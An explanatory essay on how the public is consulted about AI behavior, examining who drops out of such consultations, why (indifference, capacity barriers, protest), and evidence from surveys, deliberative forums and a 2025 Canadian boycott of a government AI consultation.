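# Interpreting abstention and protest when the public is asked how AI should behave

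## How is the public asked about AI behavior, and where do people drop out?

AI companies and governments sometimes ask the public how AI systems should behave, then use the answers in rules, training data or policy. *Value elicitation* is any organized attempt to do this, such as a survey, a ranking task, an online deliberation or an open consultation. Each has a *target population*, the people whose views the organizer claims to represent, whether or not they took part. Nearly all of that population gives no answer. A random sample of a thousand people can still describe a country fairly well, but problems arise when something other than chance decides who answers and the people writing the rules cannot tell what it was.

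In 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that people could take part only if they said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the last month and had read news about it in the last four months. This excluded people who had read the news but not discussed it, some of whom might have been glad to vote. Others may have ignored the invitation because they did not care, or declined because they thought an AI company had no business holding the vote. None of these people appear in the results, though the organizers could have learned something from those who objected.

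### How public answers become a specification

A *specification* is the set of written rules or principles for how an AI system should behave. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. Staff write both. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final text. Staff then train models toward the document and test them against it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the current constitution as a crucial part of training whose content directly shapes what Claude does. Neither company promises that its models will always follow its specification, but a sentence in one of these documents can change the replies that a very large number of people get, so it matters who had a chance to influence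 it.

Members of the public influence AI behavior most directly when they write principles or vote on them. Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, then uses these principles to train a chatbot. Developers phrase each principle as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and a grading model picks which of two responses to the same prompt fits the instruction better. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give responses like the ones picked.

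In ranking exercises, people put several replies to the same request in order of preference, without seeing any rules. Researchers compare those rankings with what the existing rules would favor and, where the two differ, draft a rule that would fit people's choices better.

Policy surveys have the loosest connection to how an AI behaves. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for a series called the Anthropic Public Record and presented the findings alongside its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent safety testing for the most advanced models. The survey's design includes no step for turning answers into rules for Claude.

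### Screening, voting and moderation in 2023

The 2023 exercise was, as far as its organizers knew, the first to use principles collected from the public in training a language model. They considered recruiting through social-media ads, newspaper op-eds, their own networks or groups such as Black in AI. Any of these would have risked *self-selection*, in which people decide for themselves whether to take part and so may differ from the target population. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team instead hired the survey company PureSpectrum, which supplied 1,002 adults meant to mirror the United States in age, gender, income and geography. The list omits race because the team relied on the company's own demographic tracking. Hiring a survey company reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, since people also choose whether to take surveys.

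People then had to pass two screening questions by picking generative AI from both a list of topics they had discussed and a list of topics they had read about. The stated reason was data quality. In pilots without the filter, people sent in confused or spammy text despite attempts to teach them about the subject. Anthropic quotes one submission that moves from "a chance at the top" to a possible vacation and stops mid-sentence.

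Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. This argument is weak because having heard of a product is a much easier test to meet than having recently read about it and talked about it, and even the easier test would have excluded 42% of Americans. Matching the sample on age or income does not fix this, because the filter excludes people within every age and income group. In describing their recruitment, the researchers do not report how many people the two questions excluded.

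It is harder to say whether the filter changed the outcome. In the Anthropic survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. But the heaviest users barely differed from everyone else on whether government should have a role in AI (74% compared with 71%). So AI use correlates with some opinions but not others, and neither question was about rules for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues recommend a fuller educational stage for communities with little exposure to generative AI, which would bring in the kind of people the 2023 filter excluded.

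Those who got through used Polis, an open-source platform where participants read short statements, most of them written by other participants, and vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". The organizers started the pool with 21 statements. They also changed the platform to require participants to cast 30 votes, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer than 30, before adding their own. This rule helped reduce duplicates and nonsense, but it also meant that someone with a firm idea who stopped after ten votes could not submit it.

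Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (Both published accounts give the average as 34 per person, which matches the number of votes per submitted statement.) Thirty-eight votes would cover only about a seventh of the statements that passed moderation, so most blanks in the voting data are for statements the participant never saw.

Moderation cut the participants' 1,127 statements to 275. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria fixed beforehand. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formed or technically infeasible, along with any that concerned product features more than values. Fewer than 852 opinions were lost, because an idea survived when only its duplicates were removed, and moderators rewrote clumsy statements when they could. "Never sexually harass", for instance, became a full sentence about the AI and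 its users. But some removals did eliminate opinions, including one participant's proposal to keep AI from people with a criminal record and another's that it report illegal activity. Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree with such decisions.

The researchers ranked the 275 statements by *group-aware consensus*, a score for agreement across the opinion groups in the votes, and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged overlapping statements and rephrased the rest as instructions, which left the 75 principles that Anthropic (2023) lists. About half the concepts matched the company's existing constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and a model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on the company's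 constitution in all nine categories of a standard test.

### Rankings in 2025, and the rounds since

For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts with no agreed ideal answer, ranked four responses to each, whatever they thought of the four as a set, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The research team drafted changes to the Spec, partly by hand and partly with an automated procedure. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred some, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

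The 80% depends a good deal on choices OpenAI made before the ranking began. Staff selected the prompts and used models to generate the responses. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Participants could write their reasons in their native language, but they had to read the prompts in English, which excluded residents of Chile or Japan who could not. OpenAI concedes that this requirement and its other criteria introduced selection bias. It also did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so they had no chance to say that the company had misread them.

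In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores built from the criteria for a good answer that participants in OpenAI's first study had written could predict how people would rank new responses. This follow-up had 982 participants, 685 from the original group and 297 newcomers. Before the test, the researchers used language-model classifiers to remove entries such as "+1" and criteria that were contradictory, unclear or largely irrelevant. They warn that eligibility rules and opt-in selection shaped the participant pool.

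Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a week in December 2025 when the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by Claude. The 80,508 people who accepted came from 159 countries, and the company writes that their answers inform how it builds Claude. Interviews have continued since March 2026, but only on Anthropic's consumer plans, so people who use Claude through an employer's account or another company's software are not invited through those products. The Public Record, with fieldwork in November and December 2025 and results in June 2026, did reach people who don't use AI, and asked about hopes, fears and government. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports smaller-scale dialogues with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, rather than with the general public. The company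 hopes these dialogues might inform the constitution.

None of these put principles to a public vote. The pattern is a little discouraging. The Public Record sampled Americans much more widely than the 2023 vote did, but its answers have the least direct path into a specification. The 80,508 interviews feed into the product, but they come only from people who had already signed up for it, so they are very unlikely to include anyone who avoids Claude on principle.

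### Seven exits

Between the target population and the finished rule, a person can disappear at several points.

| Exit | Example | Who decides | Abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reachable | An adult without internet access, when the survey runs online | Circumstances, and the organizer's choice of channel | No |
| Never invited | Someone without a Claude.ai account, when invitations go to account holders | The organizer | No |
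| Screened out | Someone who had read about generative AI but had not discussed it | The organizer | No |
| Declined | Someone who sees an invitation and ignores it | The person | Yes |
| Dropped out | A participant who stops after two prompts out of a required five | The person, unless the connection fails | Usually |
| Passed on a question | A Polis voter who presses "Pass / Unsure" | The person | Yes |
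| Contribution removed | A participant whose statement the moderators delete | The organizer | No |

*Abstention* means not giving a view when one could have given it, either by staying out altogether or by passing on a question. Declining, dropping out and passing fit that description. The remaining exits do not, because the absent person did nothing, or did answer and then lost the answer. (A random draw also leaves people uninvited, of course, but it does so without regard to what they think. An invitation list made up of customers is another matter.)

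People whom the organizer shut out should not be called abstainers, because that presents the organizer's decision as a fact about the public's attitude. An abstention may reveal what someone thinks of the question or of whoever is asking, but a screening rule shows only what the organizer wanted. Every survey has eligibility criteria, and the 2023 filter did keep out real nonsense. It still excluded people, though, so an honest organizer would narrow the claim from "US adults" to "US adults who had lately read and talked about generative AI". It is also a mistake to count every absent person as shut out, because some chose not to take part.

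Published numbers do not always show where people dropped out. About 300 members of OpenAI's original group are not among the 685 whom Hitzig and colleagues count as returning. The count doesn't show whether they never received a second invitation, ignored it, or started but didn't finish.

Survey researchers distinguish two kinds of missing data. *Unit nonresponse* means that a person in the target population gives no answers, as when a survey-panel member never opens the invitation. *Item nonresponse* means that a person takes part but leaves a particular question unanswered, as when someone tells the Public Record about job loss but skips the question on regulation. Both terms describe missing answers regardless of the cause, so the panel member who ignored the 2023 invitation and the one who failed the screening questions leave identical empty rows.

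Analysts can also drop people from an analysis for skipping a question. In the Public Record, Anthropic generally kept people who skipped a question in the base of its percentages. In its interview study, Anthropic excluded people who did not answer the question about their concerns, at least when it studied how hopes and fears go together. That analysis therefore also left out anything those people had said about their hopes.

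Many people stay out because they do not care. Others face a *capacity barrier*, a lack of time, money, language, access, knowledge or confidence that keeps a willing person out. OpenAI's study, for example, would have excluded a Chilean who uses ChatGPT in Spanish every day and would gladly have ranked its answers, but reads no English. *Protest refusal* means declining to take part because one objects to the process, its organizer, its questions or the technology, as civil-society groups did when they rejected the Canadian government's consultation on AI strategy.

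The reason people drop out does not determine where they drop out. One person who lacks English is screened out, while another who reads a little gets in and then passes on every statement with a hard word in it. Protest can also appear in a statement that a participant submits. Suppose that a participant in 2023 had voted on 30 statements and then written that Anthropic should not build the chatbot at all. No model can follow that as a principle, so the moderators would probably have removed it as irrelevant, and the final list of statements would have shown no sign of the objection.

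## Why do people stay away, and how can their reasons be told apart?

Elections raised this question long before AI companies did. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that people who vote only to influence the result will often find it isn't worth the trouble, because a single vote almost never decides anything. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term for what people get out of voting whoever wins. Textbooks now usually write the account as

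R = pB − C + D

R is the net reward from voting, and a person votes if R is above zero. The probability that their vote changes the outcome is p, and B is how much more they value their preferred outcome than the alternative. C is the time, travel and effort that voting takes. D is whatever the person gets from voting itself, such as the sense of having done a duty or the pleasure of taking a side.

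The same calculation applies to a consultation about AI. Suppose that taking part takes an hour, that a person values that hour at $20, that their chance of changing a rule is 1 in 10,000, and that D is zero. Taking part is worthwhile only if B divided by 10,000 is more than $20, so the rule must be worth over $200,000 to that person. Someone who would pay $5,000 for a better rule cares about it a great deal, but their expected benefit from taking part is 50 cents, well below $20, so they sensibly stay away.

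In an AI consultation, p is the chance that one person's answers tip the public result, multiplied by the chance that the company then acts on that result. If the first is 1 in 1,000 and the second is 1 in 10, p is 1 in 10,000. The first chance may be far higher than in a national election, since only a thousand or so people take part, but an outsider can hardly guess the second. Research gives people some grounds for expecting little to come of their answers. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reviewed projects that collect public input for large AI models and concluded that the input's effect on the model is "neither guaranteed nor transparent". *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects consulted people on particular details and left the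 main decisions to the developers.

B can include benefits to other people. Someone who values a better rule at one cent for each of 100 million users values the change at $1 million, so the expected benefit is $100 and the hour is well spent. The usual complaint about the formula is that a large enough D can explain any turnout. That is a fair objection to using the formula for prediction, but the formula is still useful as a checklist of reasons.

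Payment adds one more term. If the organizer offers $25 for the $20 hour, the person comes out $5 ahead even when p and B are both zero, so paid participants need no interest in AI. Without pay, a nurse with moderate views and two children will probably stay away. The people who come tend to be those with an intense concern (a large B), those who enjoy taking part (a large D), and those with a professional interest, such as a lobbyist whose employer covers the hour.

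An absence shows only that R, the net reward of taking part, was not above zero. Someone who doesn't care about the outcome has a B near zero, and someone who faces a capacity barrier has a very large C. A person who refuses in protest may have a larger B than anyone who took part. They may stay away because they think the exercise is a sham and their input has no chance of changing the outcome (p is zero), or because joining would feel like endorsing it (D is negative).

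### What people say when they decline

Researchers can find out which term mattered by asking people why they stayed away. For *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017), Jacquet interviewed 34 people in Belgium who had turned down an invitation to a mini-public, a forum in which randomly chosen citizens spend a day or more discussing public questions. (Citizens' assemblies are the best-known kind.) Ten had declined the G1000, a one-day national meeting in Brussels in 2011; ten the G100, a weekend in a single municipality; and 14 the Climate Citizens Parliament, three weekends in the province of Luxembourg. The organizers covered travel, food and hotels, arranged childcare, and offered lifts to people who could not come alone, but the invitations did not offer pay. About 3% of the people contacted turned up.

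The interviews lasted 45 minutes to two hours. Jacquet sorted the reasons into six kinds. "Often" in the table means a reason came up more than ten times. The last column matches each reason to the turnout formula, which Jacquet does not use.

| Reason | How often | An example from the interviews | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or work comes first | Often | A mother of three who keeps weekends for her family | High C |
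| Clash of dates | Often | A wedding, or a relative in the hospital | High C |
| The event would change nothing | Often | A businessman who could see no means of influencing anyone | Low p |
| Feeling unqualified | Less often | A construction worker who would discuss a roundabout but not social security | High C, or doubt that one's own view would help |
| Dislike of public meetings | Less often | A retired man whose neighbors had once mocked him at a local meeting | High C |
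| Rejection of politics | Less often | A man who thought politicians only pretend to listen | Low p, negative D |

These frequencies can't be turned into shares of the population, because Jacquet chose interviewees for variety and stopped when further interviews added nothing new. Many people also gave more than one reason. Some who had a scheduling conflict were sorry to miss the event, while others admitted that the conflict had given them an easy excuse. A form with a "not available" box would have put both groups in the same category.

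Those who rejected politics altogether did not distinguish between the official climate forum and the two organized by private citizens, although those citizens had stressed their independence. An AI company that hands its consultation to an outside body may therefore win over fewer of its critics than it hopes. The people who complained about lack of impact were easier to satisfy. They wanted some prospect that the forum's message would reach the wider public, and none of them demanded that its decisions be binding. Jacquet suggests that organizers explain from the outset what influence a forum could have.

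Interviews like these can make non-participants sound settled in their dislike of public affairs. *Stealth Democracy* (2002), by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, argued something similar, that most Americans would rather leave politics alone and get involved only to keep corrupt politicians in check. *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* (Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, 2010) tested this by asking 404 Americans how interested they would be in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then if they had more. If *Stealth Democracy* were right, people would want to be less involved when politics was cleaner, but only 8% answered that way. 62% would want to be more involved, and 30% gave the same answer to both questions.

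Neblo and colleagues also described a discussion session to a larger sample, and about 83% were at least somewhat interested in attending. Younger people, members of racial minorities and people on lower incomes were more interested, which reverses the usual pattern for voting. Saying yes to an imaginary session takes no effort, so the researchers also issued real invitations to discuss immigration online with the respondent's own member of Congress. Of the people they approached in 13 congressional districts, 65% agreed in principle, and 34% of those who then got a place took part. If everyone who agreed had got a place, about 22 out of every 100 people approached would have taken part, compared with 3 in Belgium.

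Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what the sessions required and how people were recruited, rather than from Americans being keener. The American session took an hour at a computer (plus four surveys and some background reading), while the Belgian ones took between one day and three weekends in a room with strangers. The American researchers also recruited from a standing survey panel, whose members had already shown that they answer requests. Neblo and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing another of their surveys, that this could make participation rates too high.

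Some people in the study agreed with statements such as that officials should "stop talking and just take action". In the imaginary version, the prospect of meeting a member of Congress did not attract them as it did others, but they were more likely than others to accept a real invitation from their own representative. When the session was with an immigration expert instead, they were no longer more likely than others to accept. Neblo and colleagues think the real invitation persuaded these people that this politician, at least, was sincere. This is not certain, because the imaginary and real versions used different samples, but it fits the result with the expert. If they are right, some people refuse because of who is asking and may accept an invitation from another organizer.

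The two-thirds who agreed to come and then didn't are a different case from people who refused outright. Neblo and colleagues found that, among people who had agreed, hardly any trait they measured predicted who would show up. The main exception was confidence in one's ability to take part in politics. They attributed most no-shows to chance, such as scheduling conflicts, so organizers should be slow to interpret a no-show as protest.

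### Asking for a reason

Economists who try to put a price on nature have been separating indifference from protest for decades. In a *contingent valuation* survey, they ask people how much they would pay for something with no market price, such as the survival of a wetland. Some people answer zero because they place no value on the wetland, which is called a *true zero*. Others give a *protest answer* of zero because they object to the tax, distrust the government that would collect it, or think it wrong to put a price on nature at all, even though they may value the wetland highly.

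The standard method is to ask everyone who answers zero for a reason, classify the reasons, and then usually drop the protest answers. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people offer $10 each to protect a wetland, 20 give true zeros and 20 protest. The average is $6 if researchers count the protests as zeros and $7.50 if they drop them. If the protesters privately value the wetland at $20 each, the true average is $10, and both methods underestimate it.

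*Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia* shows how such reasons can be sorted. Of 645 respondents, 353 would not contribute to a fund for threatened birds. Of these, 37% said they could not afford to and 32% said they already gave to another cause. The researchers classified both groups as true zeros and the 11% who would not donate to any such fund as protesters.

Counting "cannot afford it" as a true zero makes sense when the aim is to predict how much money a fund would raise. In value elicitation, the same classification would be a serious mistake because it would record a lack of time as indifference. A person with no free evenings still has views about how an AI system should behave.

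Researchers also disagree about who counts as a protester. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, surveyed 1,335 people in Germany, mostly from a university mailing list, about farm animal welfare. One question gave the price of six eggs as €1.32 and asked how much more people would pay if farmers raised male chicks instead of killing them on their first day. Most surveys ask only people who answer zero to explain why, but Frey and Pirscher asked almost everyone. Protesters made up 8.7% of the sample if they had to both offer nothing and give a protest reason, but 32.3% if a protest reason was enough, whatever they offered. Roughly three-quarters of the people with a protest reason therefore did not offer zero. An AI consultation could likewise include participants who object to the exercise but answer every question.

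Frey and Pirscher oppose discarding protesters. In their sample, people who offered zero were younger and had lower incomes than the rest, so dropping them changes who the sample represents. It also removes a moral position, since about a fifth of the reasons in this group were that animal welfare is a moral question that money cannot regulate. Discarding is also inconsistent when a survey asks only people who offered zero for their reasons, because protesters who offered something stay in. The argument for discarding is that a protest zero does not measure what the person thinks the thing is worth, so counting it as a valuation lowers the average. Both sides have a point, and earlier studies do not settle whether including protesters raises or lowers the estimate. Frey and Pirscher cite one study in which including them raised the estimated value by 46%, and another that found a negative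 relationship between protest and willingness to pay. It is sensible to publish the result with and without protesters and to report their reasons separately.

But their own category of protest is rather broad. It includes people who found the question too difficult or wanted more information, who gave 10% of the reasons under the narrow definition and 15% under the wide one. They may be confused or careful, but they aren't obviously objecting to anything. In an AI consultation, the same answer would more likely indicate a capacity barrier, which the organizers could fix by explaining the question better.

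Some researchers try to prevent protest answers instead of sorting them afterwards. *‘When to take “no” for an answer’?* (Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues, 2012) reports two field experiments, in surveys about tropical biodiversity and water supply, on entreaties, which are extra text meant to talk people out of protesting. An entreaty is reasonable when a protest comes from a misunderstanding, but when it comes from conviction, a successful entreaty hides the objection without resolving it.

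The main weakness of follow-up questions is that people who refuse to take part usually refuse the follow-up too. Frey and Pirscher's mailing list had around 18,000 addresses, but only about 9% of the people on it finished the survey. To check for bias, they compared the first third of respondents with the last third, assuming that late respondents resemble people who never answer, and found no significant difference. But someone who deletes every survey on principle may have little in common with someone who answers late.

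Jacquet had a much higher response rate, with 56.7% of the decliners he reached agreeing to an interview after he let them choose the time and place and assured them that he was not recruiting for the organizers. More than four in ten still turned down both the forum and the interview, and their reasons could differ from those in the table. Groups that refuse publicly and explain themselves leave much better evidence of their reasons than individuals who ignore an email without giving any.

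### Paying people and reminding them

An organizer can learn about motives without relying on what people say by varying the payment at random. People who would come for the higher amount but not the lower one must be staying away at the lower amount at least partly because it isn't worth their while.

Statistics Norway ran such a trial in April and May 2020, in a survey about how the first Covid lockdown affected jobs. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agency drew 10,000 adults at random and invited 92% of them to answer online. It randomly assigned each person in the online group a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 for completing the survey, so even the best offer was worth only about $11 on average. Participation was 45.7% among people with no offer, about 47.5% with a 1% or 5% chance, and 51.6% with a 7%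 or 10% chance.

The offers were assigned at random, so the groups started out alike. The researchers also found no sign that the offers changed what people reported, so differences in the answers should come from differences in who responded. Comparing the groups therefore shows what the extra respondents were like. Out of every 1,000 people invited without an offer, 457 responded, and 7.5% of them, or about 34 people, had applied for unemployment benefits. Out of every 1,000 invited with the highest offers, 516 responded, and 10.4% of them, or about 54, had applied. The highest offers therefore brought in 59 more people, of whom about 20 had applied. That is roughly a third (the researchers estimate 32%), compared with 7.5% of those who responded without an offer. The two kinds of respondent did not differ significantly in age, gender, immigrant status or schooling, so comparing them on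 these characteristics would not have revealed the difference.

Higher payment persuaded more people to take the survey but made the sample less representative of the country. Norwegian registers record employment and earnings for everyone, including people who ignored the survey, so Dutz and colleagues could compare the respondents with the whole population. Before the lockdown, respondents offered no payment had earned 18% more than the average adult, while those offered the most had earned 30% more than average.

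The reminders help explain this. On April 27 the agency sent a reminder to everyone who had not started the survey. People who responded after it had lower earnings and employment than those who had responded before, whereas people drawn in by the payment tended to have had higher earnings. Dutz and colleagues infer two kinds of non-participant. "Active" ones saw the invitation and decided that the offer was too low, perhaps because they had good jobs and little time. "Passive" ones never saw it and tended to have weaker ties to work. The payment drew in more of the active ones, and people like them were already overrepresented among the respondents.

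In the researchers' model, about 38% of the population would respond before the reminder with or without an offer, 5% only with the offer, 7% only with the reminder, 1% only with both, and 48% not at all. A reminder can therefore help an organizer separate people who never saw the invitation from those who decided against taking part, but only roughly, because someone may have read the first email, meant to answer and forgotten.

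The right remedy may vary between surveys. *Incentives and participation in a medical survey*, another Norwegian trial, tested lottery scratch cards and a prize draw and found that neither increased participation. In the same survey, 39.2% of people responded before the researchers made reminder calls, and a further 15.3% responded afterwards.

In an AI consultation, the effect of payment should depend on why people stay away. Indifferent people have no objection to overcome, so enough money should bring them in. Money also helps with a capacity barrier like lost wages, but it doesn't help someone who can't read the language. Most protesters would probably refuse any ordinary payment. Payment is therefore a decent test for indifference but a poor one for protest, because anyone who still stays away could be an objector, a person who wanted more money, or someone who never opened the email.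 In Norway, those who still stayed away made up almost half the population.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who would take part unpaid would still take part if offered money. This seems safe for a lockdown survey from a national statistics office. It is less safe when an AI company is paying, since a critic who would willingly tell the company what is wrong with its chatbot may not want to take its money. If an offer attracts eight people in every hundred and puts off two, the organizer sees only a rise of six and doesn't know that anyone was put off. The Norwegian results cannot show whether this happens, because the researchers assumed that it does not.

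Payment can also lead people to withhold their objections. Someone who thinks that an AI company should not be collecting rankings at all, but needs the $25, may rank all the responses without saying so, and will appear to have taken part willingly. An organizer can reduce this risk by paying people who object or stop early the same as those who finish, and by asking everyone at the end whether they objected to the exercise. I expect the first measure to matter more, though neither Norwegian trial tested it.

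The method that Dutz and colleagues use for reminders is harder to apply to views about AI, because it assumes that a person's answer would be the same before and after the reminder. They consider this reasonable for facts such as past earnings, but less so for attitudes. An opinion about chatbots could change in a week if a scandal breaks, and late respondents would then differ from early ones for reasons unrelated to their lateness. Statisticians who estimate the views of absent people have to make assumptions of this sort.

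Having to pay people to take part doesn't show that they don't value it, though some critics argue that it does. Neblo and colleagues quote the judge Richard Posner, who argued that if a day of discussing public issues were worthwhile, nobody would have to pay voters to do it. The turnout formula shows why this doesn't follow. The benefits of a better rule are spread over everyone who uses the system, but only the person who takes part gives up the hour. An activity can easily be worth the time to society without being worth it to any one person.

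### Removing a barrier

The most direct test of a capacity barrier is to remove it and see who joins. Suppose OpenAI repeated its ranking exercise in Chile and invited 2,000 people, randomly assigning half to the original English prompts and half to a Spanish version. If 40 people joined in the English half and 100 in the Spanish half, language had kept out about 60 in every 1,000. Comparing the two sets of rankings, with the same arithmetic as in the Norwegian survey, would also show whether those 60 wanted something different from a chatbot.

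Neblo and colleagues similarly varied the description of their imaginary sessions at random, changing whether they lasted an hour or a full day, whether they met in person or online, and whether they included a $25 payment. The payment raised interest by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. Length and location made no significant difference, which is surprising given how often people say they are too busy. The researchers suggest that people may really not mind a longer session or having to attend in person, or may be unable to picture what these would involve when answering a survey. The second explanation seems more likely, because full-time workers were markedly less willing than others to accept the real invitation, which came with a fixed date and time.

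In Belgium, the organizers removed several barriers at once, and only about 3% came. This suggests that travel and childcare were not what kept most people away. It doesn't show that they were unimportant, because there was no comparison group without childcare, and participants still had to find a free weekend, which was the biggest demand. Jacquet's interviews are in some ways a better test. Although the people asked had refused a forum, more than half agreed to talk about it when they could choose the time and place. But the interviews were also shorter and private, and didn't involve debating with strangers, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered.

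A person can also face several barriers at once, so removing one may not be enough. A single parent who speaks only Spanish and works on Saturdays will turn down the English version, the Spanish version on a Saturday, and the weekday version without childcare. Tests that remove one obstacle at a time would record this person as someone whom nothing could persuade. Many of the people who still decline after such a test may face a barrier that the organizer hasn't thought of, rather than object to taking part.

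Removing a barrier can also change a person's opinion of the organizer. A good Spanish translation lowers C, but it may also persuade a doubtful Chilean that the company wants to hear from Chile, which raises p and perhaps D. If that person then joins, the organizer will think the translation only removed a language problem, when it also answered a complaint. This mistake hardly matters for getting people to join, but it matters for working out why others stayed away.

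AI projects have produced little evidence of this kind so far. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied how 37 AI projects recruited participants and interviewed five researchers about their experience. Several projects used online sessions and flexible schedules to make participation easier. Others left out groups because those groups were hard to engage. The developers of a tool for healthcare workers, for example, did not recruit patients. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2024 interview study in which 70% of AI practitioners said their samples were not inclusive enough, and some reported that certain groups were hard to find and had little incentive to join. These organizers' reports fit the turnout formula, since the people a system affects may gain little from an hour spent improving it, especially if they never use it directly.

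Taking part is a burden even for specialists. Kim and colleagues contacted ten researchers they knew had experience in the field, offered $50 gift cards for an hour on a video call, and interviewed five. They acknowledge that their personal networks and reputations affected who responded. Members of the public who have never heard of the organizer have less reason to reply, and many projects would not know how many people had ignored them. Kim and colleagues found that published accounts often leave out details of recruitment. Unless a project records how many people it invited, on what terms, and how many accepted, nobody can compare offers or tell whether a new translation increased participation.

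## What happens when groups refuse in protest?

Most protest refusals go unrecorded because the objector deletes the invitation. But in October 2025, a large group of Canadian organizations and experts refused to take part in a government consultation on AI and published their reasons. The consultation covered national policy, such as investment, regulation and skills, rather than how a chatbot should behave, so only some of its lessons apply to specifications.

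Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry, ran the consultation from October 1 to 31 to prepare a new national AI strategy. Members of the public could answer 26 open-ended questions online or email a submission. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, also appointed a task force of experts to write their own reports.

### The objections and the demands

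Those who refused explained why in an open letter, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. The association signed it, as did the Centre for Free Expression, which counted 40 other organizations and more than 120 individuals among the signatories. They included both Canadian sections of Amnesty International, YWCA Canada, a network of women's shelters, the Quakers and dozens of professors.

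They complained that thirty days on short notice was too little time for informed answers on such a complicated subject, and that the survey used leading language and put business interests first. They also objected that the task force had no human rights or civil liberties representatives, and that the government seemed to want public approval for "an outcome already decided from behind closed doors".

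The complaint about the survey is partly right. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department's summary of the consultation, lists 26 questions. Seven are about commercializing AI and scaling up Canadian companies, and three are about safety and public trust. One asks what support would make Canada's AI champions "own the podium". None asks whether Canada should do without some uses of AI. But respondents could write anything in the answer boxes, and many used them to criticize the technology.

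The law professor Teresa Scassa shared the concern about the task force, describing its 27 members as "skewed towards industry voices" in The Canadian Press' *Experts say Ottawa’s new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025). But some members came from outside industry, including the head of the First Nations Technology Council and the director of a university center on media and democracy.

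It is harder to check whether the government had already made up its mind. The signatories pointed out that Solomon had said he wanted to stop "over-indexing" on harm prevention. After the consultation, *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, published by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, reported that the official takeaways echoed much of what Solomon and the prime minister had advocated beforehand. Both facts are consistent with a fixed decision, but also with a government that had a policy and found some support for it. Some signatories had taken part in an earlier consultation on a failed AI bill, which they considered just as flawed, and they wrote that they had "had enough". In terms of the turnout formula, they had learned to expect a very low chance of influence (p), and they thought joining would help "validate" the process, which makes D negative.

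The signatories demanded that the government extend the deadline to February 2, 2026, make the task force more representative, and rewrite the survey. Each demand addresses one of the complaints, but none addresses the suspicion that the outcome was fixed, since the government could have met all three and still ignored every answer.

### Protest and lack of capacity together

The letter is a protest, but it also cites a lack of resources. The signatories objected that the government had not given "resource-constrained stakeholders" time to consider AI's harms in their submissions. Cynthia Khoo, a technology lawyer who helped organize the refusal, later gave both reasons in an email to ministers. She wrote that these groups' views were missing from the October consultation "due to lack of capacity and out of protest". In *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI*, Marita (2026) forwarded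 the email to fellow participants.

The two reasons are hard to separate because the short deadline caused both. A women's shelter with no policy staff can't write a good submission in a month, and it may also take the deadline as a sign that nobody wants to hear from it. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, makes only the point about capacity, that short deadlines favor people with time and resources and are particularly difficult for civil society organizations, small businesses and busy individuals. A longer deadline would have removed the capacity barrier for all of them, but it would have satisfied only the protesters whose main complaint was the deadline.

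Some groups refused only in part. OpenMedia, a digital rights organization that had signed the letter, said it had chosen to "boycott answering the biased questions" in the survey, but it sent the minister a long submission on November 5 (OpenMedia, 2025). The submission reported on an August survey of OpenMedia's own supporters, which drew 3,020 responses. Almost 60% of respondents were more worried about AI's harms than excited about its benefits, and only 5% were more hopeful than concerned. The survey also covered four priorities that Solomon had set for the ministry; 81% of respondents supported Canadian sovereignty over AI, but only 10% supported encouraging Canadians to adopt it. The respondents follow a digital rights group and chose to answer its survey, so the figures are a poor guide to what Canadians in general think, though they show fairly well what one group of refusers would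 have told the government.

### What the official summary counted

The consultation went ahead without the signatories, and ISED published its summary in February 2026. More than 11,300 people gave over 64,600 answers, making it the largest public consultation in the department's history.

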